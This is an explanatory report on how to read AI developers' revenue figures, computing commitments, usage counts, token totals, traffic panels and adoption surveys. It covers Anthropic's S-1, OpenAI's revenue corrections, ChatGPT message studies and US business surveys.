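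A registration statement also includes important contracts as exhibits, which can contain financial terms that companies seldom put in a press release. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found 33 exhibits in Anthropic's filing. They show that $42 billion in notes from the chip company Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, with 9% interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash. They also show that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

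### What partners' filings reveal

Companies that do business with a developer may have to disclose facts about it even while it is private. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings by others that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before Anthropic had any public filings of its own.

Microsoft's annual report shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 30, 2026. It also shows that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion on that date for sales already recorded. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, notes that the revenue includes OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. The total is therefore more than OpenAI spent on Microsoft's computers, and it excludes what OpenAI paid Oracle and other suppliers. Microsoft's fiscal year also covers parts of two calendar years, so the total isn't directly comparable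 with OpenAI's reported cloud spending for 2025.

Other disclosures are less direct. Nvidia told investors, without giving an amount, that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded a $53.4 billion pre-tax gain in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from its stake in Anthropic, but does not disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic. Anthropic spends some of the money that Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, invest in it on computing from those two companies, so their cloud sales are an uncertain guide to what demand would be without the investments.

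### One set of accounts, several annual figures

Subtracting Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion from its half-year revenue leaves $4.731 billion for the first quarter. The table shows annual figures derived from these and later numbers. The calendar-year figure for 2025 comes from press reports.

| Basis | Calculation | Annual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | Total received | $4.5 billion |
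| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion × 4 | $18.9 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion × 2 | $32.6 billion |
| Twelve months to September 30, 2026 | Total received | About $35 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion × 4 | $46.2 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion × 4 | $67.8 billion |
| Annualized revenue on October 31, 2026 | Anthropic's own formula | About $81 billion |

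Rounding causes small differences. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives rounded quarterly figures of $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion. Multiplying these by four gives $18.8 billion and $46.4 billion.

The twelve-month total of about $35.3 billion is an inference. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of all revenue in that period. Dividing $26.1 billion by 0.74 gives the total. The press figure of $4.5 billion for 2025 supports this. Subtracting revenue for the first three quarters leaves about $2 billion for the fourth, and adding revenue for the first nine months of 2026 gives $35.2 billion.

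The $4.5 billion for 2025 is the relevant figure for California's revenue threshold. Anthropic would take in about $50 billion in 2026 if the fourth quarter only matched the third. The $81 billion figure is the best guide to current sales, but it can change quickly.

Anthropic calculates its annualized revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of pay-by-use fees by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If the split between pay-by-use and subscription fees was the same in October as in the first nine months of the year, the $81 billion figure corresponds to roughly $4.9 billion of pay-by-use fees in 28 days and $1.4 billion of subscription fees in a month.

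The 28-day window always contains four weekends, which avoids a distortion in the simpler method of multiplying one month's revenue by 12. If customers spend a steady $100 million a day, Anthropic's method gives $36.4 billion a year. The simpler method gives $33.6 billion in a 28-day February and $37.2 billion in March, so revenue appears to rise 11% even though daily spending is constant.

Temporary swings can still affect a figure based on a short window. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $71 billion on September 30, so it rose about 14% in October. Anthropic cautions that holidays can affect the figure, that nobody has independently verified it, and that it may include sales to customers later found to have broken the rules. The third-quarter figure of $67.8 billion is the average pace over three months, centered on mid-August, while the $81 billion figure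 is centered on mid-October. The pace rose about 20% between those dates, or a little over 9% a month, which is a steadier basis for a projection than October's 14%.

Growth during the year also explains why OpenAI's figures for 2025 look inconsistent. The Daily Upside, citing CNBC's sources, reports that the company took in $13.1 billion that year. Annualized revenue rose from $6 billion at the start of the year to $21.4 billion at the end. Revenue that grew at a constant percentage rate between those levels would have totaled about $12.1 billion, 8% below the reported figure. A forecaster who read "$20 billion in 2025" as the year's revenue would have started from a figure more than 50% too high.

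### Gross and net revenue through cloud partners

Anthropic records the full price of sales made through partners as revenue, treating itself as what accountants call the principal. OpenAI treats itself as an agent in certain partner sales and records only its share. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which they are, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the SEC.

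In early September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances estimated that reporting revenue net rather than gross would lower its figure by 6–10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic would still have led by about $19 to $21 billion.

The S-1 makes that estimate more credible. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If these companies keep about 16% of those sales, the average in the Reuters analysis, they receive just under 8% of Anthropic's total revenue. Subtracting 16% from all of Anthropic's revenue would therefore remove about twice as much as it should. Reducing the $81 billion for October by 6–10% gives $73 to $76 billion.

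### Working back from payments to sales

Before the S-1, Epoch AI estimated how much Claude use Anthropic sold through cloud partners by starting from a press report that Anthropic had paid those partners $360 million in 2025. The calculation is:

partner sales = payments to partners ÷ the partners' share of sales

Anthropic reportedly gave partners about half of its gross margin on these sales, meaning half of what remained after the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI did not know that margin and assumed it was between 40% and 80%, so the partners' share would be 20% to 40% of sales. The $360 million implies sales of $1.8 billion at a 20% share and $0.9 billion at a 40% share.

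Epoch AI settled on roughly $1 billion, near the bottom of this range. Later evidence suggests a higher figure. If the $360 million was a 16% share, sales were $2.25 billion, half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and close to the proportion in the S-1. The 16% share and the S-1's "nearly half" both describe 2026, and either could have been different in 2025. Still, Epoch AI's central figure may have been too low by a factor of two. A 16% share would mean a gross margin of about 32%, just outside the range Epoch AI considered.

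The unknown share is in the denominator, so halving it doubles the estimate, even if the reported $360 million is accurate. Net revenue can be estimated without knowing the share. The payments were 8% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so net revenue was about 8% lower than the gross figure.

### OpenAI's correction from $70 billion to $50 billion

Mills's *Scoop: OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 29, 2026) cited people familiar with OpenAI's finances and also reported that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Nine days later Mills corrected the total to $50 billion and said the higher figure was gross because investors wanted to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. If the July figure for business sales was net and the September figure was gross, part of the reported increase came from the change of method.

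The adjustment added $20 billion, which is 29% of the $70 billion, whereas the partners' cut is only 6–10% of Anthropic's gross revenue. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft kept the rest and paid for the computing. If the whole adjustment came from sales on those terms, those sales would total $25 billion a year, and OpenAI would book $5 billion of that.

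But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has received no share of sales of its Microsoft-hosted models since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. If the $20 billion consisted of those sales, the investor figure included revenue that OpenAI no longer shared in. Other partners' sales could also account for some of it. The public reports don't name the partners or give their shares, so outsiders can't reproduce the $70 billion. It is better to leave that figure out of a series than to treat it as a gross equivalent of the $50 billion.

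OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, The Next Web reported in November 2026. Multiplied by four, this is $40 billion, well short of the nearly $50 billion annualized for September. Fast growth within the quarter can explain the gap. At a pace of $50 billion, September brought in about $4.2 billion, which leaves $5.8 billion for July and August. With the same percentage growth each month, revenue would have been about:

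- $2.6 billion in July, or $31 billion annualized
- $3.3 billion in August, or $39 billion annualized
- $4.2 billion in September, or $50 billion annualized

This implies growth of about 28% a month. It fits the reports in August that annualized revenue was around $40 billion, and Brockman's statement that it rose more than 20% in July. It fits less well if the $40 billion described July's revenue, because the quarter's revenue would then have been at least $10.8 billion. OpenAI may calculate annualized revenue from the last days or weeks of a month, and the $10 billion is probably rounded, so a difference of this size is not alarming.

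The $70 billion figure is also inconsistent with the quarterly total. It implies revenue of $5.8 billion in September, which leaves only $4.2 billion for July and August together. That is an annualized $25 billion, OpenAI's level in February. A quarterly total is therefore a good check on a leaked annualized figure, though it usually arrives weeks later.

### Anthropic's computing commitments

Totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they cover different contracts. Before the public filing, The Information counted $517 billion of deals in 11 months, in a report that Mills cited. Tully added up seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases in the October filing and got $630 billion, of which about 70%, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable. Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion in a one-line summary.

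Anthropic disclosed commitments totaling $895.4 billion on November 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total covers purchase agreements and leases, including leases that have not started and deals made after September 30. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

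| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $441 billion | The non-cancellable part of seven contracts in the October filing |
| $517 billion | Deals that The Information counted over 11 months, before the public filing |
| $630 billion | All seven contracts, cancellable or not |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's rounded total for computing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, November 2 |
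| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's updated total, November 10 |

Anthropic's commitments did grow between the October filing and the first amendment, and its commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. But one week of new deals can't account for most of the $265 billion gap between Tully's total and Anthropic's first total. Much of that gap probably consists of commitments outside the seven contracts.

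Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion includes both firm and conditional obligations. About $213.8 billion of it belongs to arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met. Without them the total is about $682 billion. The $895.4 billion excludes computing deals with no fixed dollar amount, under which Anthropic expects to pay another $150 to $175 billion. Including them raises the total to between $1.05 and $1.07 trillion. Any of these totals is defensible if the writer explains what it includes.

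A single sum also doesn't show when the payments are due. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year through 2030 and about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. The first year's payments are much more useful than the total for forecasting costs in 2027. They average almost $18 billion a quarter, compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

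Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it, while its customers can leave at any time. The commitments therefore show how much capacity Anthropic has arranged, which may exceed demand. Chief executive Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. If the company still does so, its managers probably expect more revenue than it needs to cover these contracts. However, Amodei has an interest in reassuring investors, and he made the remark almost a year before the filing.

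### Estimating revenue before the filings

Much less information was available in early 2025. Epoch AI made half-yearly estimates of revenue in 2023 and 2024 by fitting growth curves to press reports. For OpenAI, it fitted separate curves before and after August 2023 and included a jump in February 2023, when ChatGPT subscriptions began. It had four figures for Anthropic, and the first two, an annualized $100 million in October 2023 and $875 million in January 2025, were 15 months apart.

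Epoch AI ran 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations in which each reported revenue figure could vary by about 30% in either direction and each date by about two weeks. The simulations also included many possible growth paths across the 15-month gap between Anthropic's reported figures, since most of the growth could have come early or late. The figures at either end of the gap constrain total growth over the period, but only weakly constrain how much revenue fell in each half-year.

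Google DeepMind's sales to customers were harder to estimate because its reported 2023 revenue of £1.5 billion was payment for research from other parts of its corporate group. Epoch AI compared Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude on app users, app downloads and visits to chatbot websites. It assumed that Google earned about as much subscription revenue per user or visit as its competitors, to within a factor of five, and took the geometric mean of the results. To estimate sales to software developers, it used visits to the pages that explain how to connect to each company's models.

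The factor of five accounts for most of the uncertainty. If one of these comparisons gave an estimate of $100 million in revenue, the 90% interval would run from $20 million to $500 million, even before accounting for errors in the traffic data. Some of the proxies were also biased. Many other companies copied the format of OpenAI's developer interface, so programmers who used competing models may have visited OpenAI's documentation without paying OpenAI anything.

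Epoch AI's results for OpenAI and Anthropic differed from other public estimates by at most 15%, while those for Google DeepMind differed by 48% to 85%. Other estimators probably relied on many of the same press reports, so the close agreement on OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent estimates would be. The larger differences for Google DeepMind may be partly due to different definitions, since some estimates may have included revenue from inside the company.

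Epoch AI calculated an upper limit on revenue from the Doubao models of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance stated that the models were generating 4 trillion tokens a day. If customers had paid the best Doubao model's list price of 15 cents per million tokens for every token, annual revenue would have been about $220 million. Actual revenue was probably much lower, because ByteDance also sold a cheaper model and most of the tokens likely came from its free app.

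## Usage records: users, messages and tokens

Revenue figures cover paying customers, who are a small minority of chatbot users. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had over 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Usage records also cover people who pay nothing. Developers hold complete logs but publish only totals and summaries, so outsiders also rely on chat histories that users share and on estimates of web traffic.

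### Counts of active users

OpenAI's latest count, from September 29, 2026, is 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) calls them "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include people who use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, or another product without opening ChatGPT. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese news report from the next day, attributes the 1.2 billion weekly users to ChatGPT alone. CTV News quotes another announcement, in which OpenAI claimed "more than one billion active users" for its models without saying over what period.

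The difference in wording affects the growth rate. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. The Information reported on July 28 that it had close to 1 billion, a level OpenAI had aimed to reach seven months earlier. Weekly users therefore grew about 2% a month. If the 1.2 billion also describes ChatGPT alone, growth then jumped to more than 9% a month. New products and the start of the school year could explain the jump, but so could a wider definition. A forecast that projects the faster rate into 2027 assumes that the definition stayed the same.

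Alphabet said on October 28, 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. OpenAI's figure is 20% higher, but it counts weekly users. Gemini's average weekly count could be from about 230 million, if each person used the app in only one week of the month, to 1 billion, if everyone used it every week. OpenAI's weekly count could therefore be from 1.2 to about 5 times Gemini's.

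The figures don't show which company has more users either. OpenAI's may cover several products, while Alphabet's covers one app and leaves out people who use Gemini models only through Google's search engine or email. The companies also count accounts or devices, since they can't count people directly. Someone with private and work accounts may appear twice, and a family that shares an account appears once.

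### The European Union's compulsory counts

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, sets how often companies must report their user numbers and partly defines who counts as a user. Online platforms and search engines must publish, at least every six months, their average number of monthly "active recipients" in the EU over the previous six months. For a search engine, an active recipient is someone who submitted a query and saw results that the engine had indexed. A service that averages 45 million active recipients a month, about a tenth of the EU's population, can face the law's strictest duties.

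OpenAI applies the search-engine definition to ChatGPT's web search feature. Its notices under the law give these averages:

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 31, 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 31, 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 30, 2025 | 120.4 million |

These figures are lower bounds on ChatGPT's EU audience because they omit anyone whose conversations never involved a web search. They also overstate its growth. The average nearly tripled between the last two periods, while according to Epoch AI, ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users roughly doubled during 2025, from under 400 million to nearly 800 million. A growing share of users must have been using search, either by choice or because ChatGPT searched the web more often on its own.

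A six-month average understates the latest level when the number of users is growing. If the number grew steadily at the rate in the table, the figure for September 2025 alone would have been about one and a half times the published average. Google also publishes an EU user count for its search engine, but it doesn't separately count the people who read AI-written summaries.

### Samples of ChatGPT messages

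User counts don't measure what people do with a chatbot. To find out, developers run a classifier, a model that assigns labels, over a sample of their logs. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents a study that economists at OpenAI and several universities released through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in September 2025. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details from the messages, which no researcher read. Language models then labeled one randomly chosen user message from each conversation, using some of the earlier messages as context.

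The economists had exact totals for daily messages on the consumer plans and used the sample to divide them into work and other use:

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4-fold |
| Other | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0-fold |
| All | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8-fold |

Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. About one message in ten involved tutoring, and in 56% of work messages, users asked ChatGPT to carry out a task, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

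The number of ChatGPT messages grew faster than the number of users. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 700 million a year later, a 3.5-fold rise. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people have also come to use it more often and for a wider variety of tasks. A user count alone would therefore leave out a good part of the growth in use.

The sample excludes people on business, enterprise and education plans, and anyone who refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, gave their age as under 18 or deleted their account. The first exclusion matters most for the work share, because if an employer buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff, their work messages leave the sample while their private ones remain. Some of the fall in the work share from 47% to 27% may have come from such moves.

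OpenAI now publishes a regular series of this kind, *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that writing fell from 34% to 21% of requests over that period and that practical advice now has the largest share, at 28.1%.

The number of writing requests still almost certainly rose. 34% of the 451 million daily messages in June 2024 is about 150 million, and 21% of the 2.6 billion in June 2025 is about 550 million. Unless total messages have fallen since mid-2025, people now send more than three times as many writing requests as in mid-2024.

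Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that one consumer message in five now seeks information, about the same share as for writing, but that the increase is smaller than in OpenAI's 2025 study, where the share rose from 14% to 24% in a single year. Sampling may explain part of the difference. The 2025 study took one message from each conversation, so every conversation had equal weight. In its method notes for an earlier version of Signals, OpenAI says it samples uniformly over messages, which gives long conversations more weight.

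Suppose a person has nine conversations with ChatGPT to ask factual questions, each two messages long, and one programming conversation of 18 messages. Programming is 10% of this person's use if we count conversations and 50% if we count messages. Combining the two datasets into one series could therefore show a change in behavior that never happened.

Coding help has fallen to 4.6% of requests in Signals, probably because programmers have moved to Codex, which Signals leaves out. The fall is therefore weak evidence that people program less with OpenAI's models. 三易生活 reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product, had more than 35 million weekly users by late September 2026. OpenAI warns that the Signals data likely underrepresent business and technical use.

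### Claude and OpenRouter

Anthropic's equivalent series, the Anthropic Economic Index, shows a very different mix of uses. Its January 2026 edition covers a million conversations from the Claude app and a million exchanges from Anthropic's developer interface, which lets other companies' software call the model. All of them came from one week in November 2025. Computing and mathematical tasks made up a third of the app conversations and nearly half of the developer traffic, whereas programming made up about 4% of messages in the 2025 ChatGPT study. The categories aren't identical, but a gap this wide must mostly reflect different customers, so neither company's sample represents AI use as a whole.

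Anthropic's developer sample also omits customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose marketplaces bring in nearly half of the company's revenue. A single week of data can't show seasonal patterns. And because the index gives shares of use without total volumes, it can't show whether any particular use is growing.

OpenRouter passes requests on to hundreds of models from different developers, so its records show how usage is divided among competitors. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. They work at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They could see each request's time, model, token counts and similar details, but not its text. Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, had grown to about a third of tokens by late 2025.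 Chinese open models averaged 13% of tokens over the year and reached almost 30% in some weeks.

OpenRouter is probably not representative of market shares, though Aubakirova and colleagues call it a representative lens on the use of language models. Customers who want only one developer's model can buy it directly, so OpenRouter attracts people who compare models, including cheap open ones. It also misses nearly everyone who uses a developer's own app. OpenAI (2025) reported that its developer interface was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day. At that rate, it would process 100 trillion tokens in under 12 days.

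One of the study's rankings lists DeepSeek at 14.4 trillion tokens, OpenAI at 1.65 trillion and Google at 0.82 trillion. The ranking evidently covers only open models, since the ten developers listed total just 34 trillion tokens and Anthropic is absent. It therefore does not measure the use of OpenAI's and Google's main products.

The figures on what people used the models for come from a much smaller sample. OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount, so the sample may overrepresent customers who watch their spending. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, or roughly 250 tokens. By late 2025 the average prompt was over 6,000 tokens long, so the label for a prompt of that length was based on about 4% of its text. In an automated task, that text may be standing instructions that contain little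 about the particular request.

Aubakirova and colleagues assigned customers to countries by billing address because data on users' physical location were imprecise or anonymized. A multinational company that pays from one office therefore appears to have all its usage in that office's country.

### Chat histories that users share

People can download their ChatGPT history and give it to researchers, who can then study use without the developer's help. Epoch AI has a dataset built from the histories of 5,000 Americans on the panel of YouGov, a polling company. Panelists sign up to answer surveys for small rewards. The dataset runs from December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch, to December 2025. It contains aggregate metadata, such as when conversations took place, but not the conversations themselves.

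A chat history records what a person did and can cover three years of that person's use, whereas a survey answer depends on memory. But a history covers only one chatbot and omits conversations that the person deleted or held without logging in. People who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and then gave it up are also less likely to have a history to share. If they are missing, the data understate early use and overstate growth.

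With 5,000 people, the sampling error on a share near 50% is about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. That margin doesn't include the larger risk that people willing to hand over their chat histories use ChatGPT differently from everyone else.

Researchers can check the panel against a company total. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that users in the United States sent about 330 million of its 2.5 billion daily messages. That is 1.2 messages a day for each of roughly 265 million American adults, including those who never use ChatGPT. If half of adults used it, users would average 2.5 a day. A panel whose users averaged much more than that in mid-2025 would contain too many heavy users, and researchers could give them less weight. The check is approximate because OpenAI's total includes some teenagers.

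Rutgers University runs a larger panel. Its *State of the Prompt* reports that 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults, or about one a week per adult. Health was the biggest subject, at one conversation in ten. The share of questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break. Because use changes with the school calendar, forecasters should compare September with the previous September, not with July.

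Health can be the biggest subject in the Rutgers data while practical advice leads in OpenAI's, because Rutgers sorts conversations into 28 subjects and OpenAI sorts messages mainly by the kind of help people want. A question about treating a sprained ankle counts as health in the Rutgers data and as practical advice in OpenAI's.

Smaller collections can provide more detail about each person. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses 825,000 interactions from 300 volunteers, who obtained their records under the EU's data protection law. That averages 2,750 interactions per person, enough to trace how an individual's habits change, but the group is too small and too unusual for estimating national use.

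### Token totals

A token total measures how much text the models processed, including a great deal that no person wrote or read. Several kinds of text can go into it:

- Input includes the user's message and also the earlier conversation, attached documents and the developer's instructions, which the software sends again with each new message.
- Cached text is input that the provider has already processed and stored for reuse. It costs less to handle, but a total may still count it in full.
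- Hidden reasoning is text that a model generates while working toward an answer. Aubakirova and colleagues count it as output.
- Search summaries are texts such as Google's AI Overviews.

Resending text matters most for agents, which work through a task in many steps. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens to a history that the model has to read in full at every step. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the last. The total is 210,000 tokens, of which only 20,000 are new. A person who gives this task to an agent instead of asking a chatbot one question could raise the token total a hundredfold while still counting as one user.

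Google has published monthly totals for all its products and its developer interface. It gave 9.7 trillion tokens for the spring of 2024 and far higher numbers in 2025:

| Announced | Monthly tokens, all products | Monthly users of the Gemini app | Tokens per Gemini user |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 400 million | 1.2 million |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 450 million | 2.2 million |
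| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 650 million | 2.0 million |

The last column shows that conversations in the Gemini app can't make up most of the total. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, and hardly anyone exchanges that much text with a chatbot in a month. Google also said in October 2025 that customers were using 7 billion tokens a minute through its developer interface, which is about 300 trillion a month, or less than a quarter of the total. Most of the remaining 1,000 trillion must have come from Google's own products, including search summaries, but Google's announcements didn't give a further breakdown.

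Between May and July 2025, the number of tokens Google processed doubled, while the number of Gemini app users rose by about 12%. The extra tokens could have come from longer reasoning, more search summaries or heavier use by software developers. The increase suggests that Google's computers did more work, but it doesn't measure how many more people used AI or how much more they got from it.

In February 2026 Google reported processing 10 billion tokens a minute through its developer interface, up from 7 billion in October. OpenAI reported that its equivalent figure rose from 6 billion in October 2025 to more than 15 billion in early 2026, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew only from over 800 million to over 900 million. The token figures measure use by developers' software, not by ChatGPT users, so dividing tokens by users would be meaningless.

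Token counts can grow substantially just because requests get longer. In OpenRouter's data, Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt grew about fourfold, from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, so input tokens would have roughly quadrupled even if the number of requests had stayed constant. If a company published its number of requests alongside its token counts, outsiders could tell how much of the growth came from more requests and how much from longer ones.

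Token counts are the best of these measures for estimating how much computing power inference needs, if the analyst can separate cached input from new input and output, because these types of token need different amounts of computing power. They are nearly useless for estimating how many people use AI.

### Web-traffic and app panels

When a company publishes no usage figures, analysts turn to firms such as Similarweb and Sensor Tower. These firms track the browsing and app use of a panel of people, combine this with other data, such as figures that website owners share, and use the result to estimate usage across a whole country or the world. They can cover every chatbot by the same method and publish monthly or weekly. But they can't see requests that reach a model through another company's software, and they see little of what happens inside products such as email or search.

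The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Similarweb estimated that in January 2026 ChatGPT received about 65% of visits to AI chatbot websites and Gemini a little over 20%, a ratio of about three to one. A few months later, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. Both figures may be accurate, because OpenAI's comparison includes mobile apps.

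OpenAI added that people spend four times as much time with ChatGPT as with the next largest AI app, and four times as much as with all others combined. These claims are hard to reconcile, because for every 100 hours spent with ChatGPT, the next largest app would have 25, and all the others together, including that app, would also have 25. Even allowing for rounding, all the apps below second place would together have only about six hours. OpenAI may have used different data or different sets of apps for the two comparisons. Without knowing which, a forecaster should use neither claim.

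Estimating users from traffic requires assuming how often people visit. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users when OpenAI made its claim. If the next largest app's users visited as often as ChatGPT's, one-sixth of ChatGPT's traffic would imply about 150 million weekly users.

That app was probably Gemini, and Alphabet had announced 750 million monthly Gemini users in February 2026. That implies an average of at least 175 million users a week, even if each person opened the app in only one week, so the traffic estimate is too low. Either Gemini's users visited much less often than ChatGPT's, or Alphabet counted activity that the traffic data missed. If the true weekly figure was around 400 million, the traffic estimate was too low by a factor of more than two and a half.

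Traffic panels are more reliable for following one product over a few months, because a constant bias cancels out of a growth rate. The bias changes when users switch from a website to an app, or from typing questions to letting an agent do the work. Epoch AI observed in late 2025 that people were increasingly using language models in different products and places, so panels that track chatbot websites may capture a shrinking share of AI use.

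## Surveys of people and businesses

Surveys can reach people who never use AI and so don't appear in usage records. But surveys of the same country in the same months can give very different results. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, by Allen (2026), an economist at the US Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In the first, 18% of firms used AI. In the second, 41% of workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in their jobs. In the third, 78% of workers were at firms that used AI.

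### Four surveys from 2026

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples 1.2 million businesses, divided into six groups. The Bureau surveys each group once every 12 weeks for a year, so about 200,000 businesses receive the questions in any two-week round. Only about a tenth responded during a recent period that Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% of businesses now use AI and another 28.2% expect to within six months.

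The polling company Gallup surveys employees from a web panel that it recruits at random. In August 2026, 53% of them used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The consulting firm McKinsey surveys people about their organizations. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) write in *The state of AI in 2026* that nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly used AI. Epoch AI polls US adults with the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that half of them had used an AI service in the past week.

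| Survey | Population | Sample | Question | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees, except farms | About 20,000 answers per round in late 2025 | Did the business use AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks? | Published December 2026 | 25.0% |
| Gallup | US employees aged 18 or over | 23,717 people in February 2026 | How often do you use AI in your role? | August 2026 | 53% at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, 16% daily |
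| McKinsey | Organizations in 97 countries | 1,719 people | Does the organization regularly use AI in at least one business function? | May 4 to June 8, 2026 | 89% |
| Epoch AI | US adults | 2,021 people | Which of these AI services did you use in the past week? | March 3–5, 2026 | 50% used at least one |

McKinsey's survey overrepresents large companies, so its 89% is not the share of the world's companies that use AI. More than a third of its participants work for organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, and many are top executives. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of the world economy, but this doesn't correct for company size.

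### Firms and workers

The Census Bureau has also surveyed workers, and about 55% said they use AI on the job, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* That is more than twice the share of firms that report using it. Both figures can be right because most people work for large firms, even though most firms are small.

A hypothetical economy has 100 firms and 2,000 workers. Twenty large firms have 80 workers each, and 80 small firms have five each. Fifteen of the large firms and ten of the small ones use AI. These 25 firms employ 1,250 people, of whom 60%, or 750, use AI themselves. At the other firms, 20% of the 750 workers, or 150, use AI on their own initiative. A third of the 900 users use AI every day.

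| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 25 ÷ 100 | 25% |
| Workers employed by those firms | 1,250 ÷ 2,000 | 62.5% |
| Workers who use AI | 900 ÷ 2,000 | 45% |
| Workers who use AI daily | 300 ÷ 2,000 | 15% |

A journalist could truthfully report any of these four numbers as the rate of AI adoption.

The United States has far more small firms than in this example, so most of the firms that use AI there are small. The next table combines Allen's figures on firm size with the Census Bureau's rates of AI use. Willison (2026) averaged those rates over six survey rounds up to early October 2026 in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The rate for the smallest firms is a simple average of the rates for four narrower size groups.

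| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
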